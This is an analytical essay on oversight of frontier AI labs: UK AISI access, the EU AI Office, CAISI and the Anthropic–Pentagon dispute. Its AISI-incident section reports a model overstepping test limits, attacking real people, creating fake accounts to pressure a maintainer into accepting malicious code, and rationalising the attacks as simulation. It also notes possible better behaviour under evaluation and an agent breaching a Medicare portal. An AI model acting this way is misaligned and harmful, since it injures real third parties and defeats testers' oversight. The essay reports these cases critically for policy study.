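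It also matters which model the tester could not access. Suppose a voluntary arrangement gives a tester six weeks with each of nine models and no access to a tenth, while a law would guarantee only three weeks with each of the ten. The voluntary arrangement provides more testing in total, 54 weeks compared with 30, but the model it leaves out may well be the most dangerous, because governments and companies are most protective of models with unusual abilities.

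A British law would have been a partial solution. If it applied only to models on sale in Britain, it might not have covered Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to American organisations. It could have covered Fable 5.1, the same underlying model, but Anthropic might then have had to choose between a British legal duty and an American request. A company in that position can delay its British release. Still, Anthropic could have cited a legal duty when the White House asked it to wait.

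### Publishing bad news about a partner's model

AISI's handling of an incident in its own laboratory gives some idea of whether it will publish findings that embarrass a partner. On 28 July 2026, its security team saw data leaving a testing system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. AISI then reviewed 122 runs of one cyber challenge across several models. In ten of the runs, an AI agent had taken unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations.

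Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. By Anthropic's own count, Mythos 5 went beyond the test's scope and affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The maintainer did not accept the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

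AISI published a first report on 4 August, a week after the discovery. It admitted that it had partly enabled the behaviour by deliberately allowing internet access and switching off the developers' cyber filters. AISI also stopped all relevant testing, and later tightened its limits on internet access and began monitoring tests in real time, according to Narayan.

A second report came on 23 October, the AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026). This one examined the model's conduct. The technical version, by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, describes how they replayed the test in simulation. They found that:

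- Mythos 5 frequently reasoned that the people it was attacking were part of a simulation, and gave invalid justifications for believing this.
- It frequently attacked even in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.
- Models from other companies behaved similarly, though less markedly.

Järviniemi and colleagues advise testers to treat a model's misconduct as important evidence even when the model thinks it is in a simulation. This advice is unwelcome to a lab, whose most natural excuse for the misconduct is that the model thought it was being tested.

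Anthropic published its own assessment alongside AISI's and called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty". XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better, but that the two organisations disagreed about whether this was due to improved training or to the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. This matters to customers because a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test may behave worse in ordinary use.

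AISI, a partner without powers, published a detailed, critical account of a leading lab's model less than two weeks after the reported end of the American restrictions. That counts against the claim that a research partnership always silences the tester. But several things made this incident easy to publish. Data had already escaped to the live internet and real people were involved, so AISI could hardly have expected to keep it secret. Anthropic was cooperating, so candour was less likely to harm the partnership. AISI also had its own reason to criticise the model, since any blame placed on the model reduced the blame on the test's design.

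A harder test would come if AISI found a serious flaw before release, the lab disputed it, and nobody outside the two organisations knew about it. AISI has no duty to publish such a finding, and the lab could still release the model.

### The breach of an Australian Medicare portal

A government that relies on a company to report incidents may wait a long time to learn of them. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of it until September, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), from the Australian technology magazine Information Age. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

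A voluntary agreement like Britain's would not have guaranteed earlier notice of an incident. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's November report cites agents that accessed government systems as one reason public trust in AI had fallen. Testing before release wouldn't necessarily have helped either, because an agent can do damage while a company is still developing or evaluating it.

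British ministers were in a similar position that summer. On 7 September, Narayan told Parliament about incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had reported. He said all of them had arisen in testing or development, and that existing security practices would almost certainly have prevented them. Parliament had no way of knowing then whether the list was complete, and news of the Australian breach came later that month.

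The British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, mainly from the organisations attacked, such as hospitals, energy companies and data centres. A victim may not notice an intrusion or know that an AI agent was responsible, while the lab may have a log of everything the agent did. The government has promised only to review whether its own services should be covered. The bill might therefore cover neither a British equivalent of the Medicare portal nor the lab whose agent broke into it.

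### The law that ministers promised

The British government once planned to make testing compulsory. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said legislation would make the labs' voluntary testing agreements legally binding. In January 2025 the government agreed with MPs that AI needed its own legislation, and said it would soon consult on binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025).

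By July the emphasis had changed. When an MP asked whether ministers planned to give AISI statutory powers, the answer, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), began with the economic benefits of AI and said existing regulators should oversee most AI systems where people use them. That approach makes sense for a hospital's diagnostic software, which a medicines regulator can examine, but it is much less useful for a general-purpose model, because the hospital's regulator can't inspect the model before release and has no authority over the lab.

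The government signed its memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI during the same months. There is no evidence that it dropped the legislation in exchange for them, and it may have had other reasons, such as a wish for investment and a new American administration hostile to AI regulation. But ministers had asked the companies for help with growth and public services while they were deciding whether to bind them by law, and supporters of separation worry about this conflict of interest.

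According to Jones, the Labour MP Alex Sobel was due to present a bill in September 2026, drafted by ControlAI, that would ban developing superintelligent AI in Britain and require the government to monitor its possible precursors. Bills from individual MPs seldom become law without the government's support.

### The Commons committee and the prime minister's reply

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee published its report on 18 November 2026, after the Mythos 5.1 episode and the summer's incidents. Of the ten gaps it found in British law, these bear most directly on whether a partner can also restrain a lab:

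| Gap in British law | What the government relies on now |
| --- | --- |
| No statutory access to models | The lab's consent, and in practice the US government's |
| No independent verification of safety claims | AISI's tests, where the lab allows them |
| No controls on models that labs use internally before release | What the lab chooses to tell AISI |
| No compulsory incident reports | Voluntary disclosure |
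| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Persuasion |
| Too little protection for whistleblowers | Employees willing to risk their careers |

The committee proposed keeping AISI as a technical adviser and giving regulatory powers to a separate body. It also argued that a government accountable to Parliament should decide what risk is acceptable. Under the present arrangement, a lab that disagrees with a warning from AISI can release the model anyway, without a decision by any minister.

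The MPs recognised that most of the leading developers are headquartered in the United States or China, beyond Britain's jurisdiction, so they want an international convention as well as domestic legislation. They have asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a convention in 2027, when it chairs the G20 group of large economies.

The government's formal reply would normally come within two months. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, gave an informal one before senior MPs on 30 November. AISI had just warned him in a letter that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute also saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that they would work on more powerful systems. AISI was willing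 to tell the head of its government that the whole industry's methods were inadequate, and Burnham published the letter the same day.

Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement: human control, openness about risks and incidents, independent verification, and the use of AI for good. He suggested that the independent experts could work inside the labs (Byrne, 2026, transcript of *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, asked whether the labs would accept these principles, given that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's evidence. Burnham answered that he had spoken to the leading labs and that some people there wanted intervention because they too were worried about the pace. He did not say that any lab had agreed to be bound.

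The principles address several of the gaps the committee identified, but Burnham announced no regulator, no right of access and no power to stop a release. He asked the companies to work with AISI on new standards. That is a sensible way to draw on their knowledge, but the standards could end up biased toward the companies.

### Whether powers would cost AISI the labs' trust

The main argument for leaving AISI without powers is that it would lose the labs' trust if it had them. An engineer may mention informally that a safeguard has been working oddly, but if AISI could use that remark to stop a release, the lab would send a lawyer to the next meeting. OpenAI's willingness to share prototypes and the airlines' voluntary reports to the FAA both support this argument.

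The events of September 2026 weaken the argument but do not refute it. AISI lost access even though it had no powers for anyone to fear. Its lack of powers also did not help restore access, which depended on a decision in Washington. Cavanaugh and Camilleri conclude that an operating model built around early access to the leading labs has been under threat, and they want AISI to prove its value beyond those relationships.

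Giving the powers to a separate regulator would only partly help. If the regulator relied on AISI's findings to block a model, the lab would still have reason to be guarded with AISI. If the regulator ran its own tests, it would have to compete with AISI for experts.

A law could instead require every lab to provide each new frontier model and its safety documents four weeks before release, and to report serious incidents within days. Joint research, prototypes and informal advice would stay voluntary. The law could also bar the regulator from penalising a lab for what its staff revealed in joint research, unless they had concealed something the law required them to report. A lab that fell out with AISI could then withdraw its voluntary help but would still have to provide its models. In the condition for honest reporting, this would reduce L, the tester's loss from giving bad news, but not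 to zero.

### The EU AI Office

The European Union has passed a law of roughly this kind. Its AI Act of 2024 places duties on companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU, with stricter duties for the most capable models. The European Commission is responsible for enforcing them through its AI Office. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026.

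| | AISI | EU AI Office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access to a model | If the lab agrees, often before release | Can demand it for an evaluation, including source code |
| Documents | What the lab chooses to share | Can demand them, and fine a company for misleading answers |
| Serious incidents | No legal duty on labs to report | Developers of the most capable models must report |
| Stopping a model | No power | The Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall it |
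| Largest fine | None | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

For a lab with €40 billion in yearly revenue, the largest fine would be €1.2 billion. The Commission can also take milder steps, such as asking questions, examining the model and requesting better safeguards. Together, these powers are much closer to Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid than anything in Britain.

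The incident rules would have made a difference in a case like Australia's. Under the code of practice that accompanies the Act, a company has to send its first report within two to 15 days of learning of a serious incident, depending on the type of harm. But the report goes to European authorities, so the Australian government might still be late to learn of a breach in Australia.

European officials do not necessarily see a model earlier than British officials do. The Act does not set up routine government testing before release. Under the code, companies assess their own models, usually with outside evaluators for the riskiest ones, and send the AI Office a report by about the time the model goes on sale. In the worked example, AISI's method could find the hospital flaw four weeks before release, while the AI Office might first read about it in the lab's report. But if the lab refused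 to fix the filter, only the AI Office could act.

The Commission involved industry while the code was being written. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, with comments from about a thousand participants, and the companies that make the models had separate workshops with the drafters. Campaign groups complained that this gave industry privileged access. The companies had useful knowledge, and the final text of July 2025 still included provisions for outside evaluations and incident reports, which the law describes only in general terms. Outsiders cannot easily tell what the companies persuaded the drafters to leave out.

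Companies can choose whether to sign the EU's code of practice, but they must comply with the AI Act either way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it complies. Voluntary cooperation works differently in the EU than in the UK, because a company that rejects the code still faces the same regulator with the same powers.

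The AI Office also has less technical expertise than AISI. It had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, policy officials and people working on innovation, whereas AISI has over a hundred technical experts. The power to demand source code is of little use unless the office can analyse the code. But the Act lets the Commission appoint outside experts to carry out evaluations, and a scientific panel can alert it to dangers.

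The office, which sits in the Commission's digital department, also has to both promote European AI and police it. Supporters of structural separation object most to combining these roles. An official who wants European companies to build on the best American models has a reason to hesitate before withdrawing one from the market. A large fine could also provoke the American government, which has already shown with AISI that it will intervene when foreigners examine American companies' models.

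The AI Office has had enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short a time to show how it will handle such pressure. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, and the Commission spent the first year helping the code's signatories follow it. By contrast, the FDA and the Pentagon's test office have decades of decisions that researchers can examine for leniency. The first useful evidence about the AI Office will come when a lab refuses a request for information or disputes a safety finding, and officials have to decide whether to use their powers against a company whose help they still want.

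## Political control of the testers and the buyers: evidence from the United States

The American government has few of the European Commission's formal powers over AI labs, yet in 2026 it influenced who could use the labs' newest models and barred one lab from its military supply chain. These events raise the opposite worry from capture, that politicians will use the state's testing and purchasing for their own purposes.

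### CAISSI in 2026

CAISSI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, had a turbulent year for such a small body. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads, its $10 million budget is enough for 40 people and no computers. Most of what the public knows comes from ABC News and from Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Information:

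- **April:** A new director lost the job within days of starting. At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. They were Michael Kratsios, who runs the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director.
- **The following months:** The next director resigned after a few months. The head of NIST, the centre's parent institute, has since doubled as acting director.
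- **August:** Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed. By then OpenAI had also urged policymakers to give it more money and support.
- **October:** The administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross.
- **November:** Two former officials said that people at the centre had recently received a request to report informally to a White House office. This may be part of the same change.

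A White House official said the move was planned because coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to the White House's decisions on AI. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre. It pointed instead to President Trump's new AI task force and to a report on AI risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers.

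Critics fear that the White House will politicise the centre's work, and that officials will change or mute findings to please the technology industry. Lutnick's invitation came about four months before Congress asked about the missing reports. This timing is consistent with the critics' fears but doesn't prove them, and neither Reuters nor ABC News connects Kratsios or Cairncross with the halt.

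Political control and capture by industry can also combine. If a lab couldn't persuade CAISI's scientists to soften a result, it could complain to the White House, where officials also want the United States to lead in AI and may be more willing to listen.

Others argue that the centre will gain prominence, and perhaps money, by being closer to the president. The argument is serious because a tester without powers needs someone powerful to act on its findings. If the scientists in the worked example told the national cyber director about the hospital flaw, the lab might get a phone call that afternoon, whereas a memo from the Commerce Department could take weeks to have the same effect.

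Both readings may be right, since an arrangement that gets a warning to the president's staff sooner also lets them decide whether anyone else hears it. Regular publication would make the arrangement much safer. American car-safety officials publish their crash-test data, so buyers can compare cars and researchers can check the officials' work. If CAISI started publishing again, and some of its reports embarrassed labs the president favoured, the pessimistic reading would look much weaker.

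OpenAI's support for a bigger budget is harder to interpret. A lab benefits from a competent tester whose approval customers trust, but a tester has reason to be grateful to a company that lobbies for its funding. The support was at least public, so outsiders can consider it when they read the centre's findings about OpenAI.

### Classified tests and approved users

A US executive order set up classified assessment of frontier models. Reuters reports that CAISI plays a part in the administration's framework for testing models before deployment.

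Secrecy is reasonable for part of this work, since a full account of how a model attacks a power grid would help attackers. But secrecy also makes political interference harder to detect. If officials classified the result in the worked example, hospitals wouldn't know to protect themselves, and voters couldn't tell whether a minister had ignored the scientists. Publishing a short unclassified summary that gives the number of serious flaws and says whether the lab had fixed them would reveal little to an attacker.

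By July 2026 the White House was also reportedly choosing who could use some models. Anthropic had been offering Mythos to selected organisations through Project Glasswing, and OpenAI had a similar programme called Daybreak. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) relays a CNBC report that both companies now needed government approval for their lists of partners. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's two sources disputed this.

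The government has a legitimate interest in those lists. A model that finds flaws in hospital software can help both the hospital and a criminal, and a lab may not know which applicants worry the intelligence agencies. A lab might also favour its best customers over a small hospital that needs the model more.

But officials can also grant approval as a favour to friends and withhold it from critics. A law would normally set criteria and let a rejected applicant appeal, whereas a voluntary arrangement need do neither. A lab that depends on the government for export permission or contracts is also unlikely to refuse to take part, even if the arrangement is officially voluntary. By July, every lab had seen what happened to Anthropic when it refused a demand from the Pentagon.

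### The contract and its two limits

The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, was a satisfied customer of Anthropic until early 2026. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out a largely undisputed history of the relationship.

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a version for national-security work. A Pentagon agency gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after vetting the company for 18 months. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million with Anthropic.

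Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for tasks such as analysing foreign intelligence and conducting offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. These limits were purely contractual. Anthropic couldn't see how the Pentagon used Claude and had no technical means of stopping it from breaking the terms.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on a new military platform, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put similar language into every AI contract. That month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay warning about AI surveillance and autonomous weapons, and newspapers began to report on the dispute. In private,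 Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, were still exchanging polite emails and draft clauses.

### From a deadline to a ban

The dispute then escalated within nine days:

1. On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would label the company a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without restrictions.
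2. On 26 February Amodei refused in a public statement.
3. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with up to six months for agencies such as the Pentagon. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the label on social media. He added that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic.
4. On 2 March Michael wrote a four-page memo explaining why Anthropic was a risk. Hegseth signed the formal designation the next day.
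5. On 4 March Anthropic received the notice. That morning Michael had emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract, writing that "we are very close here".

The Pentagon typically applies the "supply-chain risk" label to companies it suspects of ties to hostile governments, according to Croxton (2026), in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. The Treasury, the State Department and the housing-finance regulator, which had no part in the dispute, quickly ordered their staff to stop using Claude.

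### The Pentagon's case and Anthropic's

The Pentagon has a good argument for refusing limits set by a supplier. In a democracy, elected leaders and the law should decide how the armed forces fight, and a company that can forbid a lawful operation has a power that voters never gave it. A Pentagon spokesman quoted in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that operate without human involvement. By that account, it objected to Anthropic having any say at all.

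The Pentagon also worried that a commander in the middle of an operation couldn't wait for a supplier's approval. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders had suggested in December that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of the limits. Michael also complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports linked this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic said there had been a misunderstanding and told the Pentagon that it had no objection to that use. An early analysis in Lawfare accepted that Claude raised some real concerns about vendor reliability.

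Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to use lethal force on its own, and that the lawmakers who wrote existing law did not foresee the surveillance AI makes possible. The first argument is stronger, because a manufacturer knows its product's weaknesses better than the customer does. Congress should decide whether surveillance law is out of date, and a company has no special authority on that question. But a company can decline to sell a product for a use it considers wrong, as long as the customer is free to buy elsewhere.

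The Pentagon was free to change suppliers. Hegseth told Amodei that he had many others, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to one. The Pentagon's argument therefore justifies ending the contract, but not forbidding an aircraft maker to use Claude for its payroll. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute authorised this part of Hegseth's order.

### Two laws and two rulings

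Hegseth had labelled Anthropic a risk under two laws, so the company filed two cases on 9 March. It challenged one designation in a San Francisco district court. It had to challenge the other in the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, because the 2018 law behind that designation requires challenges to be filed there (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

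| | Section 3252, dating from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who might cause the harm | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage, malicious changes or other subversion of a system | Also "manipulate" a product so that it stops working, for whatever motive, on the majority's reading |
| Ruling | Judge Lin struck the label down on 27 August | The D.C. Circuit upheld the exclusion on 25 September, by two votes to one |
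| Retaliation for speech | Yes | No |

Judge Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. The day after Amodei's public refusal, Trump and Hegseth had attacked the company's rhetoric and ideology in their announcements. In his memo, Michael cited Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as a reason to distrust it. Other government actions were hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Hegseth had considered treating Anthropic as essential to national security, Michael had kept negotiating with it, and by April the White House was discussing how to work with the company on Mythos.

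The technical case against Anthropic also proved weak. Michael had warned that the company could disable Claude during a military operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it could not access a model once the Pentagon had installed it, and the government stopped relying on Michael's claim. It argued instead that Anthropic might secretly tamper with a future version, though the Pentagon tests each new version and decides when to install it.

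Lin also found that officials had skipped two safeguards. The law required Hegseth to tell congressional committees what milder measures he had considered and why they would not work, but his six identical letters discussed none. Pentagon rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating the contract. He said his office had taken over such assessments for AI after a reorganisation.

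The rule on risk assessments is a small example of structural separation. Michael had a conflict of interest when he wrote the assessment himself, because he was bargaining with Anthropic and a finding that it was dangerous would put pressure on the company.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the 2018 law does not require a bad motive, because its definition of risk "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The majority reasoned that Anthropic decides in training how each new version of Claude will behave, and the Pentagon can't keep using old versions indefinitely, so the Pentagon could reasonably fear that a model would refuse a task when soldiers needed it. The majority also found that the Pentagon had excluded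 Anthropic for rejecting an essential contract term, not for its views on AI safety.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought that "manipulate", listed with words such as "sabotage", meant something deliberately deceptive, and that the law did not cover a company that openly enforced limits the government disliked. She warned that under the majority's reading, the next supplier would also have to give in to the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

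The two rulings differ more over why officials acted than over the statutes. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in Section 3252, and treated the 2018 law as broader. The judges may have disagreed about motive partly because Lin was also judging Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's boycott order, which went far beyond a dispute over a contract term. The D.C. Circuit had to decide only whether the Pentagon could keep Claude out of its own supply chain.

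In practice, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems, including those that contractors supply, but other federal agencies may use it, and military contractors may use it in work unrelated to the Pentagon. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* advise contractors to consider whether to give up Anthropic's products entirely, so the ruling may have some of the effect of the boycott that Lin struck down.

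Neither case is over. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026)). The request was still pending in mid-November (Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Morse expects the full court to grant it, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026)). In the other case, Weinger reported after Lin's decision that the government was likely to appeal (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026)).

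### Who depended on whom

The government depended on Anthropic more than it suggested in public. Trump wrote that the country did not need the company's technology, but his order gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to stop using it. In April, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use Mythos, according to press reports cited in Lin's order. Lin had temporarily blocked the ban by then, so they were allowed to.

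Anthropic depended on the government mostly through other companies. Its agreement with the Pentagon was worth at most $100 million a year, but the company told the court that the measures, if they stood, could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times as much. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with worries about the label. Government lawyers pointed out that its revenue kept growing in the spring, but an injunction was already protecting the company by then.

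A government customer can therefore hurt a lab badly even if it buys little from the lab. The Pentagon could also replace an AI supplier far more easily than a missile maker, and on the day of the ban OpenAI announced a deal to supply it. Competition between suppliers usually helps a buyer get faults fixed, but in this case it also let the Pentagon punish a supplier more easily for pointing one out.

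Such punishment could deprive governments of information. Suppose the lab in the worked example tells the welfare ministry that its model is not reliable enough to decide by itself whose benefits to stop. The ministry can accept the warning or buy another model. If the ministry could also have the lab declared a security risk, the lab would face its own version of L, the loss from giving bad news, and a lab that cared only about money would keep quiet. If the expected loss were $2 billion, few contracts would be worth enough to justify the warning.

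There is some evidence of this fear. In a brief supporting Anthropic, 38 people who work in AI told Lin that the government's actions would discourage professional debate about AI's dangers. Trade associations wrote that their members feared similar treatment. These are predictions from people who wanted Anthropic to win, and it is hard to measure how often people stay silent. But other labs now know that disagreeing publicly with the Pentagon can lead to years in court.

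### What the courts, Congress and the press did

The courts did the most to restrain the government. Lin blocked the measures on 26 March, 17 days after Anthropic sued, and the injunction stayed in place until her final ruling. But protection depended on which court heard the case. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation under the 2018 law. It weighed the "risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war. Anthropic could also afford two lawsuits against the government, while a small startup might not survive the expense.

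Congress was weaker. It had written a useful safeguard into Section 3252 by requiring the defence secretary to explain why milder measures wouldn't work. But when letters arrived without the explanation, the committees did not ask for more information. Lin enforced the requirement almost six months later. In August, Congress did ask about CAISSI's missing reports. Two months later, the administration was planning to move the centre's senior officials to the White House.

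Journalists revealed the plan to move those officials, the request for informal reporting and the approval of the labs' partners. They relied largely on anonymous sources, whose accounts outsiders can't easily check. News coverage was also part of the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic, and officials' public replies became some of the best evidence against them in court.

CAISI's scientists are much less protected than Anthropic. They have no contract with government customers to defend and no obvious way to sue if their superiors don't publish a report. The two former officials who spoke to the Associated Press asked for anonymity because they feared repercussions for people still working there.
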